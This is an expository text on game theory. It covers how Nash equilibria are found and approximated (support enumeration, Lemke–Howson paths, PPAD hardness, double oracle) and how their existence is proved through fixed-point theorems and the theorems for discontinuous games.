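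The argument fails when one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In the coordination game, (1, 1) and (0, 0) are equilibria, but if player 1 aims at one and player 2 at the other, both get nothing. A weaker result holds for every two-player game with finitely many actions: the equilibria form a finite number of blocks, and pairing any x with any y from the same block gives an equilibrium. Savani and von Stengel's *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) describes a free browser-based program that lists these blocks for small games.

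### Listing the supports

With more than two actions per player the square no longer suffices, but the best-response condition still turns the search into a finite one. If one guesses the two supports, the requirement that all actions in a support earn the same gives linear equations for the *other* player's probabilities. Von Stengel works through this game, in which player 1 chooses row 1, 2 or 3 and player 2 chooses column 4 or 5:

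| | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

- **One action each.** Row 1 and column 4 are best replies to each other, and no other cell passes.
- **Rows 2 and 3.** Player 1 is indifferent if 2y₄ + 5y₅ = 6y₅, which gives y = (1/3, 2/3). Rows 2 and 3 then earn 4 and row 1 earns 3, so the support is optimal. Player 2 is indifferent if 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 4x₂, which gives x = (0, 3/5, 2/5). This is an equilibrium.
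- **Rows 1 and 2.** The same steps give x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) and y = (2/3, 1/3), another equilibrium.
- **Rows 1 and 3.** Player 1 is indifferent between them at y = (1/2, 1/2), where both earn 3. But row 2 earns 3.5, so neither is a best reply. Player 2's equation fails as well, because it has the solution x₁ = 3/2 and x₃ = −1/2.

The list leaves out the support with all three rows because making two rows tie already fixes y, and the remaining row then gives a different payoff. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy with k actions in its support has more than k best replies among the other player's actions. In such a game, the two supports in an equilibrium have the same size, because player 1's support is no larger than the set of best replies to y, which is no larger than player 2's support, and the same holds with the players exchanged.

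This method's drawback is the number of cases to check. A game with 10 actions per player has 184,755 pairs of supports of equal size.

### Labels and best-response polytopes

Equal payoffs within a support need not be the highest available, as rows 1 and 3 show, so the method solves equations for many support pairs that cannot yield equilibria. Labels include the optimality requirement from the start.

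The labels are the numbers 1 to 5. A strategy of player 1 has the labels of the rows it does not use and of the columns that are best replies to it. A strategy of player 2 has the labels of the columns it does not use and of the rows that are best replies to it. A pair (x, y) is an equilibrium if and only if each of the five labels appears on x or y. A missing label would mean that a player uses an action that is not a best reply, which the best-response condition forbids.

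In a nondegenerate game with three rows and two columns, x can have at most three labels and y at most two, so each must have its full number. Only four strategies of player 2 have two labels, and each leaves three labels for x to supply:

| y | Labels of y | Labels that x must have | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) |
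| (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | none |

The same three equilibria appear, without any false candidates.

To let a computer work with labels, one rescales the strategies. Dividing each y by player 1's best payoff against it makes that best payoff equal to 1. Player 2's strategies then become the points with y₄ ≥ 0 and y₅ ≥ 0 that satisfy

3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1 (label 1), 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1 (label 2), 6y₅ ≤ 1 (label 3).

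A point has label 1, 2 or 3 when that inequality holds with equality, and label 4 or 5 when y₄ or y₅ is zero. In the same way, player 1's strategies become the points with x₁, x₂ and x₃ ≥ 0 that satisfy

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (label 4), 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 (label 5),

and x has label 1, 2 or 3 when that coordinate is zero. The two solid shapes that these inequalities enclose are the best-response polytopes. Each flat side has one label, and in a nondegenerate game the equilibria are pairs of corners. With 10 actions per player, a polytope has at most 4,004 corners, far fewer than the 184,755 pairs of supports.

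### The Lemke–Howson path

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson found in 1964 that one can reach an equilibrium by walking along the edges of the two polytopes, without listing their corners. The walk starts at x = (0, 0, 0) and y = (0, 0). This pair has all five labels but is not an equilibrium because its probabilities do not add up to 1. Von Stengel calls it the artificial equilibrium.

One then picks a label that may go missing, say 2, and increases x₂ from zero. The increase stops at 1/4, where the inequality for label 5 becomes binding; the one for label 4 would allow 1/2. Now x has label 5, which y also has because y₅ is still zero. So y can drop this label, and y₅ rises from zero. In every later step, when one player's point gains a label that the other player's point already has, the other point drops that label.

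| Pivot | Rises from zero | Stops at | Point reached | Label gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ | 1/4 | x = (0, 1/4, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | y₅ | 1/6 | y = (0, 1/6) | 3 |
| 3 | x₃ | 1/6 | x = (0, 1/4, 1/6) | 4 |
| 4 | y₄ | 1/12 | y = (1/12, 1/6) | 2 |

Pivot 4 brings back the missing label, so the pair again has all five labels. Scaling each vector so that its entries sum to 1 gives x = (0, 3/5, 2/5) and y = (1/3, 2/3).

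The early pivots look like players replying to each other in turn. Column 5 is the best reply to row 2, and row 3 is the best reply to column 5. If the players simply kept taking turns from there, they would cycle or settle elsewhere. On the Lemke–Howson path, player 1 moves weight towards row 3 only until column 4 earns player 2 as much as column 5, rather than switching to row 3 entirely. Then player 2 moves weight to column 4 until row 2 earns player 1 as much as row 3.

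The walk cannot get stuck or loop. At each intermediate pair, exactly one label appears twice, so the walk can use exactly two edges there, one for dropping each copy. It arrives along one and leaves along the other, so returning to an earlier pair would require a third edge. Since the polytopes have finitely many corners, the walk must end, and it can only end at a pair where all labels are present.

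This also explains why the number of equilibria is odd. For a fixed missing label, every equilibrium, including the artificial one, is an end of exactly one path. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and excluding the artificial equilibrium leaves an odd number. In the example, with label 2 missing, one path connects the artificial equilibrium to x = (0, 3/5, 2/5) with y = (1/3, 2/3), and a second path connects the other two equilibria.

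Dropping a different label can lead to a different equilibrium. Dropping label 1 leads to the equilibrium at row 1 and column 4 in two pivots. Even trying every label may not find all the equilibria. Von Stengel cites a game by Robert Wilson, with three actions per player, in which every label leads from the starting point to the same equilibrium although two others exist.

The counting argument needs a nondegenerate game. Most games are nondegenerate, because almost any small change in the payoffs removes the ties that make a game degenerate. Osborne's table of M, T and B against L, C and R, which has two equilibria in single actions, is degenerate. T and B give player 1 the same payoff against R, and R remains a best reply for player 2 whenever player 1 mixes T and B with probability at most 1/3 on T. Every such mixture forms an equilibrium with R, so the game has infinitely many equilibria.

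If both players get 1 for choosing the same one of n actions and 0 otherwise, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each nonempty set of actions the players can mix over. Quint and Shubik conjectured in 1997 that no nondegenerate game with n actions per player has more. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2025) proved the last open case, that a nondegenerate game with five actions per player has at most 31 equilibria. The conjecture is false for six actions per player, because von Stengel had already built such a game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured limit of 63.

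### What finding an exact equilibrium costs

Savani and von Stengel constructed games in which the Lemke–Howson path is exponentially long, whichever label the algorithm drops first. A faster algorithm might still exist, so these games don't settle whether the problem itself is hard.

Computer scientists use the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994, to describe how hard it is to find an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains that NP-hardness, the usual standard for showing that a problem is hard, does not fit because it concerns problems where a solution may or may not exist, and an equilibrium always exists. PPAD is based on a puzzle called End-of-Line, which uses a network of up to 2ⁿ points where at most one arrow enters and at most one arrow leaves each point. The network is too large to write down in full, but two small circuits compute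 the point before and the point after any given one. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. One must exist, since a line that starts has to stop somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

PPAD contains every search problem that a polynomial-time calculation can turn into End-of-Line. Finding an equilibrium belongs to it because a Lemke–Howson path is such a line, with the artificial equilibrium at its start. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that End-of-Line can also be turned into finding an equilibrium, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved this for games with two players. Finding an equilibrium is thus PPAD-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and a proof that none exists would also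 settle P versus NP. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if no computer can find an equilibrium of some games in a reasonable time, the players' own adjustments are unlikely to reach one quickly.

Finding a particular kind of equilibrium can be harder still. Each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has an index of +1 or −1, and every Lemke–Howson path has one end of each sign. The artificial equilibrium has index −1, so the indices of the real ones add up to +1. In the example, x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) with y = (2/3, 1/3) has index −1 and the other two have index +1. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, showed that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is as hard as the version of End-of-Line that accepts only the end of a line, not another start. That version is at least as hard as the original, and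 probably harder.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

If exact equilibria take too long to compute in large games, one can ask how tightly a fast algorithm can limit either player's gain from deviating. The size of a gain depends on the scale of the payoffs, so suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which makes 1 the largest possible gain.

Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found in 2006 that two best replies and one averaging step guarantee a 1/2-approximate equilibrium. For any row i, let column j be a best reply to i, and let row k be a best reply to j. Player 1 plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 plays j.

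Player 1's best payoff against j is u1(k, j), and the mixture earns the average of u1(i, j) and u1(k, j). The gain is therefore half of u1(k, j) − u1(i, j), which is at most 1/2. If player 2 switches to some other column l, the payoff changes by

½ [u2(i, l) − u2(i, j)] + ½ [u2(k, l) − u2(k, j)].

The bracket for row i is zero or negative, because j is a best reply to i. The bracket for row k is at most 1. So player 2 cannot gain more than 1/2 either.

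In the game above, if we start from row 2, player 2's best reply is column 5, and player 1's best reply to that is row 3. These are the same replies that opened the Lemke–Howson path. Player 1 therefore mixes rows 2 and 3 equally, and player 2 plays column 5. Each could gain 0.5 in the table's units by switching strategies. If we divide player 1's payoffs by 6 and player 2's by 4, so that both run from 0 to 1, the gains are about 0.08 and 0.125. Both are below the guaranteed limit of 1/2, which has to hold even for the worst game.

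Later algorithms lowered this bound to 0.382, to 0.364 and, in 2008, to 0.3393. It stayed there for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* lowered it to about 0.30954. Like the algorithms behind 0.3393 and 1/3, theirs adjusts the pair of strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' gains until no direction reduces it further. The larger gain is convex in each player's strategy but not in both together, so the descent can stop while it is still well above zero. The algorithm then builds a better pair by mixing the strategies where it stopped with others from the last step of the descent.

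Earlier work had found games on which the older algorithms do exactly as badly as their guarantees allow, so progress required a new way of mixing. OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, proposed and refined the candidate methods and developed the proof. A preprint by Davit Gondauri, with a guarantee 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3, directly prompted this work.

For symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reaches an approximation error of about 0.29289. It starts from an auxiliary zero-sum game that also gives a short proof of 1/3. One player names two actions i and j, the other names one action k, and the first receives a(i, k) − a(k, j), where a(i, k) is the payoff from playing i against k. Linear programming finds optimal strategies and the payoff v that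 they produce.

Let z be the optimal mixture over k. Against z, the best action earns at most v more than the lowest payoff that z itself can get. If both players of the original game use z, neither can therefore gain more than v. The optimal mixture over pairs (i, j) gives a distribution s for i and a distribution t for j, with a(s, k) ≥ a(k, t) + v for every k. Averaging this over k, with weights from s and then with weights from t, gives

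a(s, s) ≥ a(s, t) + v ≥ a(t, t) + 2v ≥ 2v.

If both players use s, each earns at least 2v and could earn at most 1, so neither can gain more than 1 − 2v by switching strategies. Either v is at most 1/3 or 1 − 2v is below 1/3, so one of the two mixtures always limits the gain to at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then adjust s by mixing in strategies against which the near-best replies earn little. One adjustment lowers the bound to 0.323, thirteen lower it to 0.3, and more bring it toward 0.29289.

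### How far approximation can go

In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta discovered a method for finding an approximate equilibrium. For any fixed tolerance ε, it is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. If each player has N actions, about (log N)/ε² of them are drawn at random from each player's equilibrium strategy. Playing each action with its frequency in the sample earns nearly the same as the original strategy against every action, so the sampled strategies form an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε. A computer can find one without knowing the original equilibrium by trying all samples of that size, which takes about N to the power (log N)/ε² steps. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, since with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1 the sample already has about 700 draws.

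In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved that for some small constant ε, no algorithm does much better. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that solving End-of-Line with circuits of size n takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Under this assumption, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee a tolerance below some positive limit. The value of this limit is unknown, as is whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for tolerances between Rubinstein's constant and 0.30954.

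A stronger tool became available on 25 September 2026, when OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had posed about a decade earlier. The conjecture concerns networks of simple gates that add, copy or compare numbers between 0 and 1. The gates may form loops, so finding consistent values for all of them is like finding a fixed point. Researchers already knew that finding these values is PPAD-hard when every gate must work. The conjecture, set out in detail in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), is that the problem stays PPAD-hard even when a constant fraction of the gates may fail and the rest need only work to within a constant error. OpenAI proved the original, more demanding form, in which the translation from End-of-Line makes the problem only slightly longer, as *Exploring the Tractability Frontier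 of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes.

For two-player games, the benefit is for tolerances ε that shrink as the game grows. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to show that the sampling method is then essentially the fastest possible, including the ε² in its exponent. Earlier arguments had not ruled out a faster method with ε in place of ε². Golowich's proof assumed both the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. The conjecture has since been proved, so the result now depends only on the hypothesis.

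That hypothesis still stands, although in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude refuted the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which is about a problem in logic called 3-SAT. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms do not directly contradict the PPAD version, because they save only small factors in the exponent and the PPAD version already allows such savings. The paper also shows that approximation can be harder with more than two players. Under the PPAD version, for every tolerance below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximate equilibrium within that tolerance.

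### Games too large to write down

All these methods need the payoff table as input. Some games are too large to write as a table, but a best reply is still easy to compute. For example, a robot crossing a building has far too many possible paths to list, but given the probability that each spot contains a sensor, a standard shortest-path calculation quickly finds its best path. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003 for a problem of this kind, in which an opponent places the sensors. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best reply to a given mixed strategy.

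1. Start with one or a few actions for each player.
2. Solve the small game in which only these actions are available.
3. Call each player's oracle to get a best reply, in the *full* game, to the other's strategy in that solution.
4. If neither reply earns more than the player already gets, stop. Otherwise add the new replies and return to step 2.

The procedure must stop because there are finitely many actions to add. When it stops, each strategy is a best reply to the other among all actions, so the pair is an equilibrium of the full game. In a zero-sum game, the value lies between the payoff player 1 gets when player 2 best replies to x and the payoff player 1 gets from a best reply to y. The gap between these two payoffs shows how close the current answer is.

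Suppose that two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100. A player whose number is higher by exactly 1 wins 1 from the other, and a player whose number is higher by 2 or more loses 2. The algorithm starts with both players at 1. The best reply to 1 is 2, and in the small game with 1 and 2, both players choose 2. The best reply to 2 is 3, and in the small game with 1, 2 and 3, both players mix with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. No number from 1 to 100 earns more than zero against this mix, so the algorithm stops after using only three numbers. It would use the same three if the players could choose from a million.

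The number of rounds depends on where the players start, though. If both begin at 100, every number from 1 to 98 is a best reply. An oracle that always returns the highest of these leads to 98, then 96, then 94, and the algorithm needs more than fifty rounds. Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that double oracle can take exponentially many rounds in some large families of zero-sum games, and that in some of these families this happens however ties are broken. Hazan and Koren showed in 2016 that any algorithm that uses a best-reply oracle needs close to the square root of N steps in the worst case, even just to approximate the value of a zero-sum game with N actions per player.

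Outside zero-sum games the stopping rule remains valid, but step 2 becomes the hard problem of this section, and the small game may have several equilibria. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues adapted the method to games such as poker, where even best replies are hard to compute. Their method, policy-space response oracles, trains a neural network by trial and error to play well against the opponent's current mixture and uses the result as an approximate best reply. This weakens the check in step 4, because if training misses a profitable deviation, the measured gain is too small and the algorithm can stop at a pair of strategies that a better opponent would exploit.

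## Proving that an equilibrium exists

Sometimes the equations for the best replies have no closed-form solution. One can often still prove that an equilibrium exists, so that a numerical search has something to find. Suppose that in the standard duopoly a firm producing q also pays e^(q/10) for wear on its machines. Firm 1's first-order condition becomes

90 − 2q1 − q2 − e^(q1/10)/10 = 0,

and no formula in elementary functions gives q1. But firm 1's profit still has a single peak for every q2. The peak moves continuously with q2 and never lies above 90, because higher outputs push the price below 30. The same holds for firm 2, so the composed map R1(R2(q1)) is a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 90 to itself. The difference R1(R2(q1)) − q1 is zero or positive at q1 = 0 and zero or negative at q1 = 90. Somewhere between, it must be zero, and that q1 is firm 1's output in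 an equilibrium. A numerical search puts it at about 29.4 for each firm.

This argument works only if each strategy is a single number and each player always has exactly one best reply. A mixed strategy over three actions is not a single number, and a tie gives a player more than one best reply. Kakutani's theorem covers both cases.

### Kakutani's theorem

Let S be a non-empty set of points in n-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point s of S a set F(s) of points of S. In 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved that some s belongs to its own image F(s) under these conditions:

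- S is compact, which in n-dimensional space means bounded and including its edges, and convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
- Every F(s) is non-empty and convex.
- The graph of F is closed. If sₙ approaches s, tₙ approaches t, and each tₙ is in F(sₙ), then t is in F(s).

If every F(s) is a single point, the theorem reduces to Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point.

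The proof is short on the interval from 0 to 1. F(0) contains a point at or to the right of 0, and F(1) contains a point at or to the left of 1. Cut the interval in half and pick any point in the image of the midpoint. If it lies at or to the right of the midpoint, keep the right half, and otherwise keep the left half. Repeating this shrinks the interval to a single point s. At every stage, the left end has an image point at or to its right, and the right end has one at or to its left. Limits of these image points give a point p at or to the right of s and a point q at or to the left of s. Since the graph is closed, F(s) contains both p and q, and since F(s) is convex, it also contains s, which lies between them.

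According to McLennan and Tourky's *From Imitation Games to Kakutani* (2005), Kakutani wanted a simple proof of von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games. Debreu (1975) traces Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to a lemma in von Neumann's 1937 model of economic growth.

### Nash's proof of 1950

Nash takes S to be the set of all pairs of mixed strategies and F to be the joint best-reply map R. Each condition then follows from a simple fact about expected payoffs.

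- The mixed strategies over two actions form a line segment, those over three actions form a triangle, and so on. These shapes are compact and convex, and so is the set of pairs.
- R(x, y) is never empty, because one of finitely many actions must earn the most against y, and no mixture earns more.
- R(x, y) is convex. If x and x′ both earn the highest payoff m against y, then any mixture of x and x′ also earns m, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities.
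- The graph is closed. Suppose xₙ is a best reply to yₙ for every n, so that u1(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ u1(x′, yₙ) for every x′. If xₙ approaches x and yₙ approaches y, both sides converge, because expected payoffs are continuous. The inequality survives in the limit, so x is a best reply to y.

Kakutani's theorem implies that the best-response correspondence R has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. The theorem requires S, the set of strategy pairs, to be convex. If the players in matching pennies could not randomise, S would consist of four separate points and would not be convex.

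Nash thanked the mathematician David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem as a way to simplify the proof. In *Non-Cooperative Games* he used Brouwer's theorem instead. Let gᵢ be the larger of zero and u1(i, y) − u1(x, y), player 1's gain from switching to action i. The 1951 proof replaces each probability xᵢ by

(xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + g₂ + …)

and does the same for player 2. This function is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At least one action that player 1 uses there earns no more than x earns on average, so its g is zero, and the formula divides its probability by 1 + g₁ + g₂ + …. The probability stays the same only if all the gains are zero, which means that x is a best reply to y.

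### Continuous choices

When players choose outputs or prices instead of probabilities, the strategy sets and payoffs must meet conditions that hold automatically under randomisation. Gérard Debreu stated these conditions in 1952. Each strategy set must be compact and convex, and each payoff must be continuous in the pair (x, y) and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. Quasi-concavity means that any strategy on the line between x and x′ earns at least as much as the worse of the two. If a strategy is a single number, the payoff cannot fall and then rise as that number increases. *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2015) shows where each assumption enters the proof. Continuity on a compact set guarantees that a best reply exists, quasi-concavity makes the set of best replies convex, and continuity also gives the best-reply correspondence a closed graph.

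The standard duopoly meets these conditions once outputs are capped, although its profit function is not concave. When q2 = 30, firm 1's profit peaks at 900 and falls to −2,700 at q1 = 90, where the price reaches zero. Just before that point each extra unit reduces profit by 120, and just after it by only 30. A concave function's slope never rises, so profit is not concave, but it still has a single peak. The strategy sets are not compact because outputs have no upper limit. Capping outputs at 90 makes them compact without changing any equilibrium, since no output above 90 is ever a best reply.

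With the fixed cost of 800, firm 1's profit is no longer quasi-concave in its own output. Against a rival producing 33.4, firm 1 does equally well at 0 and at 28.3, but loses nearly 800 by producing a very small amount. The game still has three equilibria. Debreu's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that violates them may or may not have an equilibrium.

Debreu also let each player's feasible strategies depend on what the other player does, as a shopper's budget depends on wages and prices. The feasible sets must then be non-empty and convex and must vary continuously with the other player's choice. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used this version to prove that a competitive economy has prices at which supply equals demand in every market.

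The proof does not need the sets of best replies to be convex. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2025) replaces convexity with a weaker condition, roughly that the set of best replies is in one piece and has no holes. In one example, player 1 picks a point in the plane and wants at least one of its coordinates to be close to the same coordinate of player 2's point. The best replies form a cross centred on player 2's point, which is not convex but satisfies the weaker condition.

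A game may have no equilibrium if a player's set of best replies is in two separate pieces. Suppose both players choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 wants to be close to player 2 and gets −(x − y)², while player 2 wants to be far away and gets (x − y)². Player 1's best reply is to copy y. Player 2's best reply is 1 if x is below 1/2, 0 if x is above 1/2, and either 0 or 1 if x is exactly 1/2. The map that combines the two players' best replies sends 1/2 to 0 and 1 but not to any number between them. It has no fixed point, so the game has no equilibrium.

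Randomising helps here too, but a probability distribution over a whole interval is a point in an infinite-dimensional space, which Kakutani's theorem does not cover. In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each extended the theorem to such spaces, so a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even if the payoffs are not quasi-concave. In the game of approach and avoidance, player 1 chooses 1/2 in equilibrium, and player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Player 1's expected loss from x is (x − 1/2)² + 1/4, which is lowest at 1/2, and 0 and 1 are both best replies to 1/2 for player 2.

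Glicksberg's theorem often makes it possible to prove in a few lines that an equilibrium exists. For example, *Competitive Pricing Using Model-Based Bandits* applies it to a game among competing sellers. The paper assumes lower and upper limits on the margins sellers may quote, which makes the strategy sets compact.

### Imitation games

These proofs use fixed-point theorems to show that equilibria exist, and one can also use the existence of equilibria to show that fixed points exist. Let f be any continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y from this interval. Player 1 gets −(x − y)² and player 2 gets −(y − f(x))², so player 1's only best reply to y is y, and player 2's only best reply to x is f(x). The composed map is therefore f, and (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when x = y = f(x). If f(x) = cos x, both players choose about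 0.739, the number that equals its own cosine.

The payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave in each player's own strategy, so Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium and hence a fixed point of f. The same construction works in any number of dimensions. A proof of Debreu's theorem that didn't use a fixed-point theorem would therefore give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem.

Randomising adds no equilibria to this game. If y is random with mean μ, player 1's expected loss is

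E(x − y)² = (x − μ)² + the variance of y.

Player 1 cannot affect the variance, so Player 1's only best reply is x = μ. Player 2 then faces a definite x, and Player 2's only best reply is f(x). *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents this argument and credits it to Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky.

The imitation games in McLennan and Tourky's own proof have finitely many actions, and player 2 is the one who copies. They use these games to prove Kakutani's theorem from scratch:

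1. Start with any point x₁ of S and pick any y₁ in F(x₁). After m rounds there are points x₁ to xₘ with image points y₁ to yₘ.
2. Let both players choose a number from 1 to m. If player 1 chooses i and player 2 chooses j, player 1 loses the squared distance between xᵢ and yⱼ. Player 2 gets 1 if j = i and 0 otherwise.
3. Find an equilibrium of this game. The next point, xₘ₊₁, is the average of the y's, weighted by player 2's probabilities.
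4. Pick any yₘ₊₁ in F(xₘ₊₁) and return to step 2.

By the identity for the expected loss, player 1 minimizes that loss by choosing the xᵢ nearest to xₘ₊₁. Player 2 copies only numbers that player 1 uses, so xₘ₊₁ is an average of points in the images of the earlier points nearest to xₘ₊₁. Since S is compact, the sequence has an accumulation point x*, and x* is in F(x*) because F has a closed graph and convex images. The proof is not circular, because the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds the equilibrium in step 3 without using a fixed-point theorem.

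For the cosine function with x₁ = 0, the next points are 1, 0.540, 0.770, 0.718, 0.744, 0.736 and 0.740, already close to 0.739.

Imitation games are also used to prove that equilibria are hard to compute. In *Imitation games and computation* (2010), McLennan and Tourky show how to turn any finite two-player game into an imitation game whose equilibria correspond one for one to those of the original. Imitation games are therefore no easier to solve than two-player games in general. Rubinstein's proof that equilibria are hard to approximate closely also builds on imitation games, as *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) notes.

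### When the best reply does not exist

Suppose the two firms competing on price face the demand of the standard duopoly but have unit costs of 10 and 20. If firm 2 charges 20, firm 1 earns 500 by matching that price and about 999 by charging 19.99. As with equal costs, there is no smallest undercut, so R1(20) is empty. This happens because the payoff is discontinuous where the prices match. Compactness still holds if prices are limited to the interval from 0 to 120.

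No pair of prices is an equilibrium. If the lower price is above 20, a firm that shares the market or sells nothing would gain by undercutting. If firm 2 sells at a price below 20, it loses money and would do better selling nothing. If firm 2 charges exactly 20 and firm 1 charges 20 or more, firm 1 would gain by undercutting. In the only remaining case, firm 1 charges 20 or less, serves every buyer, and would gain by raising its price closer to firm 2's.

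The game does have an equilibrium if firm 2 randomises, a solution that the economist Andreas Blume described in 2003. Firm 1 charges 20, and firm 2 draws a price at random between 20 and 30, with every price in that range equally likely. The chance of a tie is zero, so firm 1 sells 100 units and earns 1,000. If firm 1 charged 20 + d instead, it would keep its buyers with probability 1 − d/10, and its expected profit would be

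(10 + d)(100 − d)(1 − d/10) = 1,000 − 10d − 10d² + d³/10,

which is below 1,000 for every d from 0 to 10, apart from d = 0 itself. Firm 2 earns nothing, but it could win buyers only by charging 20 or less, which would not earn it a profit either. So although firm 1 has no best reply to a price of 20, it has one to firm 2's random price.

### Edgeworth's cycle

In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth argued that when sellers have limited capacity, prices may never settle. Suppose that 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to $10, and that two sellers each have 60 units, which cost nothing to supply. The seller with the lower price sells all 60, and the other sells to the remaining 40 buyers. If their prices are equal, each sells 50.

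If prices are in whole cents, the best reply to any price from $6.68 to $10 is to charge one cent less. The best reply to $6.67 is to charge $10, because selling to the 40 leftover buyers at that price brings in $400, while selling 60 units at $6.66 brings in $399.60. If the sellers take turns, prices fall cent by cent from $10 to $6.67, jump back to $10 and start falling again.

Quasi-concavity fails in this game. When the rival charges $8, a seller's revenue rises to almost $480 as its own price approaches $8 from below, drops to about $320 just above $8, and climbs to $400 at $10. If sellers can charge any price, continuity fails too, and there is no best reply to any price above $6.67, up to and including $10.

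The version in whole cents is finite, so it has a mixed equilibrium by Nash's theorem. With continuous prices one can calculate such an equilibrium directly. Let G(p) be the probability that the rival charges less than p. A seller charging p sells 40 units if the rival is cheaper and 60 otherwise, and must earn the same from every price in the support. One of those prices is $10, which earns $400 because the rival is almost certainly cheaper. Hence

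p [60 − 20 G(p)] = 400, which gives G(p) = 3 − 20/p.

G rises from 0 at p = $6.67 to 1 at p = $10. A seller who charges less than $6.67 earns less than $400 even if it sells all 60 units, and one who charges more than $10 sells nothing, so neither seller can gain by deviating. The average price is about $8.11. The equilibrium covers the same range of prices as the cycle, but the sellers choose prices at random instead of repeatedly undercutting each other.

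### Theorems for payoffs that jump

A natural way to prove existence with continuous prices is to find equilibria on finer and finer price grids and take a limit. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium on each grid. But the limit may not be an equilibrium, because prices that differ on every grid can become equal in the limit, making payoffs jump. Theorems for discontinuous games either give conditions under which the limit is still an equilibrium or allow the tie-breaking rule to change.

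In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved that a mixed equilibrium exists if the strategy sets are closed intervals and the payoffs are bounded and satisfy three conditions:

- The payoffs jump only along particular curves, such as the line where the two prices are equal.
- The sum of the payoffs at any pair is at least as high as the levels it approaches at nearby pairs.
- A player whose payoff jumps at some strategy can move slightly to one side of it without ending up worse off. A weighted average of the two sides may also serve.

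Edgeworth's game meets the conditions. At a common price p the sellers together earn 100p, and they earn nearly the same at slightly different prices. A seller who slightly undercuts the other raises its earnings from 50p to nearly 60p. The game between firms with costs of 10 and 20 violates the condition on the sum of payoffs. If both firms charge 20, they earn 500 together, but if firm 1 charges slightly less, they earn almost 1,000 together.

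Some discontinuous games have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. In an example that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 a number y, both from 0 to 1. Player 1 loses 1 to player 2 if y is above x by less than 1/2. Nobody wins if y = x or y = x + 1/2, and in all other cases player 1 wins 1 from player 2. Player 1 cannot guarantee an average of more than 1/3, and player 2 cannot hold player 1's average below 3/7. If this zero-sum game had an equilibrium, these two numbers would be equal. The game violates the condition on moving to one side because, when both players choose 1, player 2 gets 0, but any lower number gives player 2 −1, and no higher number is available.

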